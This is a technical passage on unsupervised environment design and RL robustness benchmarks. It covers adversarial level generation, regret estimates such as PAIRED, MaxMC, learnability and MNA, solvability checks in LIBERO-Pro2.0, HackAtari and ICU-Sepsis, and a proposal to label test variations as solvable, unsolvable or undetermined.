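In Lava World, with λ set to −10, the agent searches for a goal that the adversary can hide in any of 24 cells, most of which are lava. Without a penalty, the adversary learned to choose only lava cells. The agent then learned to jump straight into the lava, which loses less reward than searching for 20 steps. Training on uniformly random goals led to the same behaviour. With FARR, the adversary had to use goals on the platform, and the agent learned to search for them.

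The choice of solver affected the results. When Lanier and colleagues trained the agent, the adversary and the specialist side by side instead of using PSRO, the strategies kept cycling, and the agent's worst average score over the platform goals never rose above −9. That is still better than −10, so one policy can find every platform goal within the threshold, which makes the goals jointly solvable.

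The other three tasks use the simulated robots HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2D, in episodes of 200 steps. At each step, a horizontal force pushes the robot's torso:

F = 200X − 100

X is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution. The adversary sets the distribution's two parameters, α and β, each between 0 and 10. If both are 10, X is usually near 0.5 and most pushes are weak. If α is 10 and β is close to 0, X is almost always near 1, so the robot faces a constant push at nearly full strength.

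For each robot, the experiments used three values of the threshold λ and measured the agent's worst score over the feasible variations. FARR did well at all three. The adversary without a penalty always chose forces too strong for the agent to learn anything. Random training and an adversary rewarded for regret did well only in some cases, such as Hopper with λ = 600.

FARR had an advantage in this comparison because it trained with the same threshold λ that defined the test set, while the other methods didn't use λ at all. The results therefore show how useful the threshold is to a developer who knows it, but not that FARR would win if the developer had to guess it.

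### The cost of a reference set

To run these tests, Lanier and colleagues needed to know which variations were feasible. In Lava World, they could work this out directly. For the robots, they chose 11 values each of α and β and trained seven specialists on each of the 121 combinations, for a total of 847 training runs per robot. At 7 million steps per run, HalfCheetah alone needed about 5.9 billion steps. They could use the same runs for all three thresholds, because λ only affects which scores count as good enough.

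The cost grows quickly with the number of parameters:

| Parameters, with 11 values each | Combinations | Training runs with 7 specialists each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 847 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 9,317 |
| 4 | 14,641 | 102,487 |
| 5 | 161,051 | 1,127,357 |

Even this reference set may leave out solvable variations. A variation counted as feasible only if the seven specialists reached λ on average, but one specialist that reliably reaches λ is enough to show that the variation is solvable. During training, FARR uses only one specialist per variation, and if that specialist learns badly, FARR treats a solvable variation as infeasible. The theorem about equilibria assumes that V*(θ) is known, so it doesn't rule out this error.

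Specialists can also make a task look easier than it is for the agent. In Lava World, a specialist can learn the way to its one fixed goal, but the tested agent has to search. With a stricter threshold, every platform goal could be feasible even though no single policy could find them all in time. The penalty would then not stop the adversary from mixing goals in a way that no agent can handle. The gap between specialist and agent is probably smaller for the robots, because their policies have memory and can detect how the force behaves from their own movements.

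### Rewarding the adversary for regret

Dennis and colleagues reward the adversary for the agent's regret, V*(θ) − J(π, θ), instead of setting a threshold. They use the term "unsupervised environment design" for the general problem of generating useful training environments. Researchers in this field usually call a variation a "level".

If every failure scores 0, regret on an impossible level is 0. If failures can have different scores, the theorem's reward conditions keep regret on impossible levels small. Suppose failures score between 0 and 0.1 and successes between 0.8 and 1. Regret is then at most 0.1 on an impossible level and at least 0.7 on a level that the agent fails but another policy can complete. The adversary therefore gets more reward from a solvable level that the agent fails than from any impossible one.

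Lava World doesn't meet these conditions. If the goal is in the lava, an agent that searches the platform for 20 steps scores −20, while one that jumps into the lava immediately scores about −15. The searching agent's regret is therefore about 5, although no policy can reach the threshold. In the experiments by Lanier and colleagues, the adversary rewarded for regret chose some goals in the lava, though most of its goals were on the platform.

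Common maze tasks break the conditions in a different way. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026), an agent that reaches the goal after T steps gets a reward of 1 − 0.9 · T/T_max, where T_max is the time limit. Failures score 0, so impossible mazes have no regret, but successes score from 0.1 to almost 1. An agent that scores 0.3 in a maze where 0.95 is possible has a regret of 0.65. If it fails in a long maze where the best possible score is 0.2, its regret is only 0.2. The adversary may therefore choose a maze that the agent solves slowly over one that it fails to solve.

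True regret requires V*(θ), so all practical methods estimate it. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, trains a second agent on the same levels and estimates regret as:

best score of the second agent over several attempts − average score of the first agent

If neither agent can complete a level, the regret estimate is zero, so the adversary gains nothing from impossible levels. In tests on new mazes, agents trained with PAIRED solved a large labyrinth in 40% of trials. Agents trained against an adversary that did not use regret solved it in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes never did.

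But the estimate is also zero for a solvable level that neither agent has learned to complete. Mead and colleagues found this problem in mazes where the agent sometimes has to fetch a key and unlock a door. The second agent trains on the same levels as the first, so if those levels rarely require the key, neither agent learns to use it. The adversary then gets no reward for building mazes that require the key, and the agents did very badly when tested on them.

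Taking the best of several attempts causes a different error when outcomes are random. In the coin-toss task, both agents are right half the time and no policy can do better. But the second agent's best score over four attempts is 1 with probability 0.94, so the estimated regret averages 0.44 although the true regret is 0.

### Estimates from the agent's own episodes

Prioritised level replay (PLR) needs only one agent. It generates random levels, scores them from the agent's own episodes, and trains the agent repeatedly on the highest-scoring ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) connected this method to regret and introduced two widely used scores. Both use the agent's value estimate v(oₜ), its prediction at step t of the reward still to come.

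Positive value loss measures how often and by how much an episode goes better than the agent predicted. If δₜ = rₜ + γ · v(oₜ₊₁) − v(oₜ) is the prediction error at step t, the score is the average over all steps of:

max(0, δₜ + γκ · δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)² · δₜ₊₂ + …)

The constant κ, between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later errors get. If the agent expects no reward on an impossible level and receives none, every term is zero.

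Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) scores a level by averaging R_max − v(oₜ) over the episode, where R_max is the agent's highest return on that level so far and v(oₜ) is the return it predicts from observation oₜ. If the agent has never completed the level, R_max is 0, so the score is zero or negative as long as v isn't negative.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested both scores on a simulated robot that navigates with a laser sensor. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across agent success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC correlated slightly with success rate. Positive value loss varied so much that levels the agent had mastered often scored as high as levels it was still learning. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that poor value estimates are the cause, since the robot sees only a small part of its surroundings. *PACE* (2026) also identifies errors in the value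 estimate as a source of bias. It adds that scores based on complete returns avoid this bias but vary more and take more computing time.

Rutherford and colleagues propose a different score, learnability:

learnability = s(1 − s)

where s is the agent's success rate on the level. It is highest at s = 0.5 and zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. The factor s is the chance that an episode gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − s is the most that its success rate could still improve. Their method runs the agent on thousands of random levels and takes half of its training levels from those with the highest learnability. It produced more robust agents than PLR did in the tasks they tested.

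Learnability doesn't measure regret, and the paper restricts it to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure. The corridor shows why that restriction matters. The robot that always tries to move is already the best possible, so its regret is zero at every slip probability. But its scores are not, if it has succeeded at least once and its value estimates are accurate:

| Slip probability p | Best achievable score | True regret | MaxMC | Learnability |
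|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.633 | 0 | 0.367 | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 0.377 | 0 | 0.623 | 0.235 |
| 0.7 | 0.047 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.045 |

At p = 0.7, the robot will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 episodes. MaxMC then treats the score from that lucky episode as the best achievable and gives its highest rating to the least solvable corridor in the table. A benchmark that adds noise to sensors or motors would cause the same error.

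### A new estimate and a rule for unsolved levels

Mead and colleagues argue that the older scores favour levels the agent can already complete. Their own estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), looks for moments in an episode when the agent's prospects were better than at the start. In a deterministic environment, another policy could repeat the agent's actions up to that moment and then continue as the agent normally would. If v gives the true expected return of the agent's policy, and we leave out discounting:

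regret ≥ max over t of [ reward collected before step t + v(sₜ) ] − v(s₀)

Suppose an agent turns left or right at random at a junction. Its expected score is 0.9 after turning left, 0.1 after turning right and 0.5 before the turn. A policy that always turns left scores 0.9, so the agent's regret is at least 0.4. MNA averages such estimates over different starting steps and look-ahead lengths.

However, a learned value estimate can be too high. Suppose the agent predicts a score of 0.2 at the start and then 0.7 when it sees the goal behind a wall. If there's no way around the wall, the true regret is zero, but the formula gives 0.5. An adversary could exploit this by building impossible levels that look promising.

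Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never completed. They call such levels "approximately unsolvable" because computing solvability exactly is often impractical.

They compared the scores within PLR and within ACCEL, a related method that also makes small changes to high-scoring levels. They also tested their own method, DEGen, in which a trained generator builds each level piece by piece as the agent explores it. The table gives the average success rate on human-designed levels over eight training runs. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares.

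| Training method | Score | Mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | None | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Rutherford and colleagues | Learnability | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| PLR | Positive value loss | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| PLR | MaxMC | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| PLR | MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| ACCEL | Positive value loss | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| ACCEL | MaxMC | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
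| ACCEL | MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| DEGen | MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.49 |

MNA helped most in mazes with a key. Few random mazes require the key, so a good score has to identify those few. DEGen did best in both kinds of maze, but it took about four times as long to train as PLR.

In Sokoban, MNA was no better than MaxMC with PLR and much worse with ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest that this is because most solvable Sokoban levels are already hard, so a score that favours harder levels may help less. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible, since a single unreachable box or marked square makes a level unsolvable, but they don't attribute the result to these levels because both scores are zero on them.

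All the MNA results use the rule for unsolved levels, so they don't show how much the rule contributes. They do show that an agent can learn well even when its training method ignores every level the agent has never completed, but they don't show whether those levels were unsolvable.

### The solvable share of random tasks

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) addresses that question more directly by checking solvability separately from the agent's results. Its method generates both a grid of rooms and an instruction of one to five steps, such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". Many random combinations of grid and instruction are impossible, for example because the grid has no red square.

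The check goes through the instruction step by step and tests whether the agent can reach the objects it needs. If the agent can't, the check opens a locked door that has a matching key within reach and tries again. It tracks different orders of opening doors because opening one can make a later step impossible. For example, an agent can't stand in front of a locked green door if it has already unlocked the only one.

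They applied the check to random samples, mostly five batches of 4,096 problems. In one version, they drew the grid and the instruction independently. In the other, the instruction could mention only objects in the grid:

| Type of problem | Solvable if drawn independently | Solvable if the instruction uses objects in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| All grids, steps in a fixed order | 2.7% | 83.4% |
| All grids, more than one possible route | 3.9% | 84.8% |
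| Six rooms with 17–20 objects, 1 step | 30.9% | 85.8% |
| Six rooms with 17–20 objects, 2 steps | 10.6% | 80.9% |
| Six rooms with 17–20 objects, 3 steps | 4.2% | 78.5% |
| Six rooms with 17–20 objects, 5 steps | 0.6% | 75.1% |

When the task and the grid are drawn independently, each extra step in the task makes more than half of the remaining solvable problems unsolvable, because every object mentioned has to be in the grid and within reach. Choosing only objects that are in the grid prevents most of these failures, but a needed key may still be behind the door it opens.

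As described, the check doesn't account for the limit of 512 steps per episode, so it shows that the agent can reach what it needs, but not that it can finish in time. If some problems that pass the check need more than 512 steps, the true solvable shares are lower.

The share of solvable problems had a large effect on training. With independent draws, agents trained on random problems solved almost nothing. When instructions used only objects in the grid, agents trained the same way solved about 92% of the human-designed test problems, roughly as many as agents trained with PLR and ACCEL. Those two methods did almost as well with independent draws because they used MaxMC to choose problems for repeated training, and the solvable share of the chosen problems rose to nearly 100% during training.

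This is good evidence that MaxMC rejects impossible problems in a deterministic environment, but it doesn't show how many solvable problems MaxMC also rejects. By the end of training, PLR was choosing instructions with two or three steps when most random problems were impossible, and with four or five when most were solvable. This weakly suggests that PLR missed some of the harder solvable problems.

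### Telling hard levels from impossible ones

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and every agent has failed a deterministic level so far and expects to fail again. The table compares what the estimates give if the level is impossible and if it is solvable but hard:

| Estimate | Impossible level | Solvable level that no agent has completed |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 1 | 1 |
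| FARR's specialist | Infeasible | Infeasible |
| PAIRED's second agent | 0 | 0 |
| Positive value loss | 0 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0 |
| MNA with the rule for unsolved levels | 0 | 0 |

Only true regret separates the two cases, and computing it requires V*(θ). A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help if it used only the same failed episodes. Suppose the earlier door with the six-digit code stands next to a broken one that never opens. An agent that types one random code per episode for 10,000 episodes will fail every time at the broken door and has a 99% chance of failing every time at the working one. If we initially gave a door a 50% chance of working, those 10,000 failures should lower our estimate only to 49.75%.

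An agent's failures are stronger evidence that a level is impossible if the agent would probably have succeeded on a solvable level. If its chance of success per episode on a solvable level is s, then n independent failures multiply the odds that the level is solvable by (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.01, 500 failures reduce the odds to less than a hundredth of what they were. For the working door, s is one in a million, so 500 failures barely change the odds. In practice, s is unknown, and it is lowest for the hardest levels, which are most easily mistaken for impossible.

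Rutherford and colleagues tested a training method that sampled only levels known to be solvable and scored them by failure rate, 1 − s. The resulting agents were about as robust as those trained with learnability as the score. When impossible levels could also be sampled, the failure-rate score performed badly, because those levels have the highest failure rate.

The Sokoban results show how the opposite error could occur. Mead and colleagues took their 20 test levels from a published set of puzzles, so all of them are presumably solvable. On four of them, all nine training methods had a success rate of zero over eight runs each. Treating unsolved levels as unsolvable would have excluded a fifth of the test set.

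An agent can also fail because it is pursuing something other than the level's goal. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses a language model to write new levels for the survival game Craftax, and uses learnability to decide which levels to build on. The game rewards simple actions such as eating, so an agent may collect these rewards and ignore the goal. The language model then can't distinguish a level that is too hard from one the agent isn't trying to solve. To fix this, the method adds a bonus for reaching the goal, set to at least twice the agent's recent average return in the full game. A failure is then more likely to mean that the level is too hard for the agent, but the level could still be impossible, because the check on new levels only makes sure that the code runs.

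Wrongly rejecting a solvable level during training usually does little harm, because the agent can learn from other levels and may encounter a similar one after it has improved. In a benchmark, the same mistake permanently removes some of the hardest tests.

A benchmark can still use the successful episodes from such a training run, because on a deterministic level the recorded actions can serve as proof that the level is solvable. For levels that no agent completed, a planner or a check like the one by Furelos-Blanco and colleagues can provide separate evidence. Running that check on the levels an estimate rejected would also show how many of them are solvable.

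## What current benchmarks check, and how to report undecided cases

Benchmarks differ widely in how they guard against dropping solvable variations and keeping unsolvable ones.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark released in October, changes 40 simulated robot-arm tasks and relies mainly on human review. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, introduce HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games that are mostly meant to be easier than the originals. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built a model of hospital treatment that is small enough to solve exactly. The table compares them with three test suites from earlier sections:

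| Benchmark | Check | Who or what performs it | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LIBERO-Pro2.0* | Two recorded runs of every changed task in each of six rounds | The authors, watching a robot policy | The change works as intended and looks feasible; the task is solvable if a run succeeds |
| LIBERO-MOR, by Chen and colleagues | Episode counts, labels and a working success test | An audit of the test records | The tests ran as planned, which says nothing about solvability |
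| HackAtari, by Delfosse and colleagues | Scores on 15 variations | People who practised the original game | The scores that people reach are possible |
| ICU-Sepsis, by Choudhary and colleagues | The best achievable score | Dynamic programming | Exactly which thresholds a policy can reach |
| *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* | Twelve successful demonstrations of each long-horizon task | A scripted planner | The demonstrated layouts are solvable with the planner's information, which doesn't cover the new test layouts |
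| ProbeAgent, by Huang and colleagues | A reference solution passes and doing nothing fails | A program, followed by an AI reviewer | Some solution passes the test |

### Six rounds of human review

LIBERO is a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* applies 42 kinds of change, called shifts, to 40 LIBERO tasks. Of these shifts, 22 are in place when the episode begins and 20 happen while the robot is working. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* keeps 1,648 of the 1,680 possible combinations of task and shift. It leaves out the other 32 because the shift didn't apply to the task or the combination failed review.

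In each round, the robot policy π0.5 attempted every changed task twice. This produced 19,776 recordings over the six rounds, or more than 82 hours of video. The authors checked that each change appeared as intended, that objects were in sensible positions and that the robot still had a feasible path. For changes in timing, they also checked execution logs when necessary. They corrected faulty cases and retested them.

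This is a good way to find a floating object or a blocked drawer. But if π0.5 fails in both runs, the reviewer has to imagine how a better policy would have succeeded. It is hard to judge by eye whether the arm has enough time, or whether a distorted camera image still contains enough information.

The evidence of solvability is probably stronger for the 1,313 combinations meant for training. Each has 30 trajectories, collected from π0.5, human demonstrations and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol working with the coding tool Codex. If at least one of the 30 succeeds, the task is solvable for a controller with the same information. The 335 combinations used for evaluation have no such demonstrations, so the main evidence is how the 17 tested policies performed on them.

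### A timing shift that defeated fifteen policies

The results for shift S20 show why it matters which policies a benchmark tests. The table gives success rates in percent for the four groups of LIBERO tasks:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 93.3 | 88.3 | 73.3 | 91.7 | 86.7 |
| X-VLA | 98.3 | 91.7 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| π0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 13.3 | 1.7 | 5.0 |
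| Cosmos Policy | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| FastWAM | 11.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Best of the other twelve | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

Without the first two policies, S20 would look almost impossible. Their success shows that the robot can still do many of these tasks.

According to the benchmark's appendix, S20 either adds a fixed delay or changes one of three settings: how often the robot receives commands, how often the policy replans, or how many planned actions it carries out before replanning. Each task's configuration determines which change applies, but the paper doesn't list these choices.

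A delay or a new command rate is part of the environment. The other two settings affect how the policy itself runs, which already differs between policies. OpenVLA-OFT predicts 8 actions at a time, π0.5 predicts 10, Cosmos Policy 16 and FastWAM 32. The benchmark keeps each policy's action format and prediction length, and provides the sensor inputs it requires. If S20 made every policy carry out 16 actions before planning again, Cosmos Policy could do so, but π0.5 would have to take 6 of those actions without a prediction.

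X-VLA's success therefore proves solvability if every policy that can run on this simulated arm is permitted. For a narrower set, such as policies that predict 8 actions at a time, it proves solvability only if one of them could copy X-VLA, which requires access to the observations X-VLA uses and the ability to send equivalent commands at the same times.

Suppose S20 halves the command rate, so each command lasts twice as long. A policy that specifies how far the arm should move would overshoot, while one that sends target positions might be unaffected. The first policy could compensate by halving its commands, so the task would still be solvable with its action format. The paper doesn't test whether such a difference explains the results.

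Other experiments offer hints about what S20 does. In one, five policies carried out anywhere from an eighth to all of their predicted actions before taking a new observation. Average success under five other shifts stayed between 19.2% and 24.1% across these settings, so a change of this kind alone seems unlikely to cause a collapse. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues delayed actions by five steps, and π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 14.5% to 35% of episodes, while none of the four exceeded 0.8% under S20. The two benchmarks use different tasks and time limits, but S20 may well be harsher than a five-step delay.

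The results also leave the two Goal tasks undecided at λ = 0.8, because each number for a task group is an average over two tasks. X-VLA's 48.3% on Goal could mean near-perfect success on one task and none on the other. If both tasks in a group had equally many runs, LingBot-VA's 91.7% on LIBERO-10 means at least 83.4% on each task, and X-VLA likewise exceeded 80% on both Spatial tasks and both Object tasks. The published percentages suggest about 30 runs per task, so a rate just above the threshold could be due to luck.

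### The best result for every shift

The full results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* allow the same comparison for all shifts, across 167 pairs of a task group and a shift. In 144 of these pairs, at least one of the 17 policies succeeded in 80% of runs or more, so it had an observed success rate of at least 80% on at least one task in the group.

Sometimes the evidence that a perturbed task can be solved comes from a single policy. In one shift, an object appears near the basket just before the robot puts something into it. On the Object tasks, 16 policies never succeeded and LingBot-VA always did. Without LingBot-VA's results, the scores would not have shown that these tasks were solvable.

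In the other 23 pairs, no policy averaged 80%. When the target object moved as the robot approached it, the best result on LIBERO-10 was 40%. That score may be close to the best achievable, or all 17 policies may react badly to moving targets. Nobody has proved an upper bound on the achievable score for any of these pairs.

No single policy reached 80% in more than 112 pairs. The 144 successes therefore don't show that one policy could handle them all.

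### Results that may reflect the test

Some patterns in the scores suggest a problem with the test itself. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* combines shifts and concludes that policies robust to single shifts aren't reliably robust to combinations of them. One of its main examples is S09, which changes the shape of an object or container and how the two fit together. Five policies succeeded in 70% to 88% of runs under S09 alone, 87% to 99% when only an object's colour changed, and 9% to 13% with both changes.

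All five rates are close to 12.5%, or one task out of eight. The policies may have succeeded almost every time on one task and never on the other seven. The same pattern appeared in the other two combinations that included S09. A change of colour can confuse a policy, but it doesn't make an object harder to insert. Combining the changes may have altered the scene in an unintended way, and the paper describes human review only for single shifts.

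A simple way to find out is to record the actions of a successful run under S09 and replay them with the colour changed. Colour has no effect on the physics, so the replay should succeed if the simulator is deterministic. If the replay fails in a deterministic simulator, the combination changed something besides the colour.

In another experiment, the authors paused the robot after a change during the episode. Cosmos Policy then did surprisingly well, succeeding in at least 96% of runs under each of the 20 such shifts, which would be strong evidence that they are solvable. But when the target object moved during the episode, the pause raised success from 22% to 98%, although the policy reached only 64% when the object was in a new position from the start. Waiting doesn't explain why an object that moved partway through would be easier to handle than one that started in a new position. The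 pause may have weakened or prevented the change, in which case these successes don't show that the original shifts can be solved.

The LIBERO-MOR results are odd at the mildest perturbation level. Chen and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 97% of unperturbed episodes, but in only 74.5% when the camera images had light JPEG compression. Each of the 22 perturbations lowered its success rate by at least 21 percentage points at the mildest level. Some other difference between the perturbed and unperturbed runs may have caused part of this loss. A run with the perturbation switched on but set to zero strength would show whether it did.

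### What human players show

In HackAtari, Delfosse and colleagues created more than 224 variations of 33 games by changing values in the games' memory. One variation stops the cars in Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a road.

To check that such changes make games easier, they recruited 128 or 134 people (the paper gives both numbers) to play 15 of the variations. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. Players' average scores were higher on the variation in 13 games and lower in two, Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. The learning agents did worse on most of the same variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the deep RL agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

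People always played the variation last, so practice may explain part of their improvement. This weakens the claim that the variations are easier, but not the evidence that their scores are possible.

We learn less from the human scores when the agent scored far above human level in the original game. Suppose an agent scores 20,000 in the original game and 4,000 in the variation, where people average 5,000. The agent could have scored at least 1,000 more in the variation, but we don't know whether any policy could score 20,000 there.

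A variation can also make survival easier but lower the best achievable score. In Kangaroo, the player earns points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching a baby kangaroo. One variation removes the dangerous monkeys, along with the points for punching them, so it isn't a relaxation with respect to the score unless the player can make up those points elsewhere.

### Exact solutions, planners and reference solutions

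The best achievable score in ICU-Sepsis is known. Choudhary and colleagues used records of about 17,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, to build a model with 716 states and 25 actions. In each state, they allowed only treatments that met a cut-off of 20 cases, and they removed states where no treatment did. This makes the estimated probabilities more reliable, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome for the patient.

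The proof comes from value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, which gives a best possible survival rate of 0.88 in the model, against 0.78 for treatments chosen at random. The model is therefore solvable at λ = 0.85 and unsolvable at λ = 0.9. An agent that reaches a survival rate of 0.80 has achieved only a fifth of the possible improvement over random treatment. Researchers who perturb the model's probabilities can repeat the calculation for each variation.

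Showing that a larger task can be solved usually requires a witness, meaning a system that solves it. In the tests from *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning*, some of the best witnesses are other versions of the tested system. On a peg-insertion task, the full system succeeded in only one of eight new layouts, while a version that skipped checking its learned skills succeeded in all eight. That version used the same observations and a smaller set of skills, so the seven failures were avoidable. The paper attributes them to a misleading test report that steered the full system away from a useful skill.

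Besides shortcuts and missing rules, the AI reviewer that Huang and colleagues used for ProbeAgent found other defects that a passing reference solution doesn't reveal. In 323 of 1,451 rounds of test building, the success test didn't measure the requested outcome. In 255, the test required something the instructions didn't mention, and in 92, nobody could follow the instructions as written.

### Avoidable collisions

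For driving tests, a simple formula can often replace a search for a better policy. A car at speed v with reaction time r and maximum deceleration b needs this distance to stop:

stopping distance = v · r + v² / (2b)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, stops in 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead, the car can avoid it by braking. The braking policy is a witness that the environment can be solved, if the car can detect the obstacle in time and the road offers the assumed grip.

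If the obstacle appears 30 metres ahead, the car can't stop in time, but it may be able to steer around it. A rule based only on braking would wrongly classify this collision as unavoidable. Without information about the neighbouring lane, the case is undetermined.

Proving that a collision is unavoidable requires assumptions in the car's favour. Suppose the obstacle appears 10 metres ahead and the car has to move 2 metres sideways to miss it. Even if the car brakes fully from the first instant, it reaches the obstacle within 0.57 seconds. If its acceleration can't exceed 8 metres per second squared in any direction, it can move at most 1.3 metres sideways in that time, so no driver could avoid the collision.

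### The bias from keeping only solved variations

The simplest way to avoid impossible tests is to keep only variations that some existing method has solved. Every remaining test is then solvable, but the selection favours the method used to filter them and methods like it.

The results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* show how large this effect could be. Its authors did not filter by success, but suppose they had kept only the pairs where π0.5 succeeded at least 80% of the time:

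| | All 167 pairs | The 91 pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Average success of π0.5 | 70% | 94% |
| Average success of LingBot-VA | 75% | 86% |

The filter would reverse the order of the two policies. It would also discard 76 pairs, although another policy reached 80% in 53 of them.

Filtering with all 17 policies would be fairer and would keep 144 pairs, but it would still remove the 23 in which none of the policies did well.

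Selecting tasks because an agent fails them causes the opposite bias. Huang and colleagues start from tasks that the tested agent initially fails, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses. For a later comparison, they chose five environments that separated the agents well. Failure rates in those environments ranged from 22% to 94%, but would probably be different in ordinary use.

### Reporting three categories

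A benchmark can avoid both kinds of selection by keeping every variation and labelling each one solvable, unsolvable or undetermined. Suppose that of 100 variations, 60 are labelled solvable, 15 unsolvable and 25 undetermined. An agent reaches the threshold in 45 variations. All 45 are among the 60 labelled solvable, because reaching the threshold in an undetermined variation would prove that variation solvable.

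We want to know what share of the solvable variations the agent solved. If none of the undetermined variations is solvable, the share is 45/60, or 75%. If all of them are, it is 45/85, or 53%. In general, if the agent solves a variations, S are solvable and N are undetermined:

a / (S + N) ≤ share solved ≤ a / S

This range isn't a confidence interval. Running the same agent more often would not narrow it, unless the agent succeeded in an undetermined variation. A new witness lowers the upper end and a new proof of unsolvability raises the lower end:

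| State of knowledge | Solvable | Unsolvable | Undetermined | Share solved by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 60 | 15 | 25 | 53% to 75% |
| After 10 new witnesses | 70 | 15 | 15 | 53% to 64% |
| After 10 new proofs instead | 60 | 25 | 15 | 60% to 75% |
| After both | 70 | 25 | 5 | 60% to 64% |
| After witnesses for the last 5 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 60% |

A modest amount of training can produce new witnesses. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies with an obstacle blocking the arm's path, and each succeeded in fewer than 20% of runs. It then trained π0.5 further on 800 demonstrations with various shifts and 800 without, and the resulting policy reached 96.3% success on tasks outside this training. If the five policies had been the only evidence, this result would have moved variations from undetermined to solvable.

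Two agents can be ranked even if their ranges overlap. Suppose a second agent solves 50 of the 60 solvable variations, so its share is between 59% and 83%. The first agent's range is 53% to 75%, but the second agent's share is always higher because both shares have the same unknown denominator.

The 167 pairs in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* give a rough real example. If we count the 144 pairs with a successful policy as solvable and the other 23 as undetermined, LingBot-VA reached 80% on 67% to 78% of the solvable pairs, depending on how many of the 23 can be solved. For π0.5 the range is 54% to 63%. An exact report would need the results for each task.

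Undetermined variations are likely to be concentrated at the strongest perturbations, so it helps to report results separately for each strength. Suppose 40 of the 100 variations are mild and all solvable, and the agent solves 36 of them, or 90%. The 60 strong variations include 20 solvable, 15 unsolvable and 25 undetermined ones, and the agent solves 9. It therefore solves between 20% and 45% of the solvable strong variations, depending on how many of the undetermined ones are solvable. The overall range of 53% to 75% doesn't show how uncertain the agent's performance is under strong perturbations.

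A benchmark that uses a score instead of a pass mark can report a range for regret. For example, if an agent scores 0.55 in a variation where the best known policy scores 0.60 and no policy can exceed 0.67, its regret is between 0.05 and 0.12.

### What a benchmark needs to publish

Other researchers can check and improve these labels only if the benchmark publishes the evidence behind them:

| Item | Details to publish |
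|---|---|
| Definition of success | The threshold, the time limit and whether random events are fixed |
| Permitted policies | Observations, action format, memory and decision time |
| Exact variation | Every changed parameter, including timing settings, and the software version |
| Evidence of solvability | The witness policy or its actions, any extra information it had, the random seeds, and the number of runs and successes |
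| Evidence of unsolvability | The upper bound or proof, its assumptions and a program to check it |
| Undetermined variations | The methods tried, the number of attempts and the computing time |

The exact variation matters for S20, for example, because researchers could use its settings to work out whether other action formats allow the commands that X-VLA and LingBot-VA used. Results for each task would also show how far X-VLA's success on Goal extends to both tasks.

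Reporting the search budget for an undecided variation helps others decide what to try next. The variation needs a better attempt if only ten minutes of random search failed to solve it, but it may be a good candidate for a proof of unsolvability if months of training failed.

The labels also need a version number, because one new witness can change the reported range for every agent. If the benchmark keeps each agent's result for every variation, anyone can recalculate the old ranges without running the agents again.
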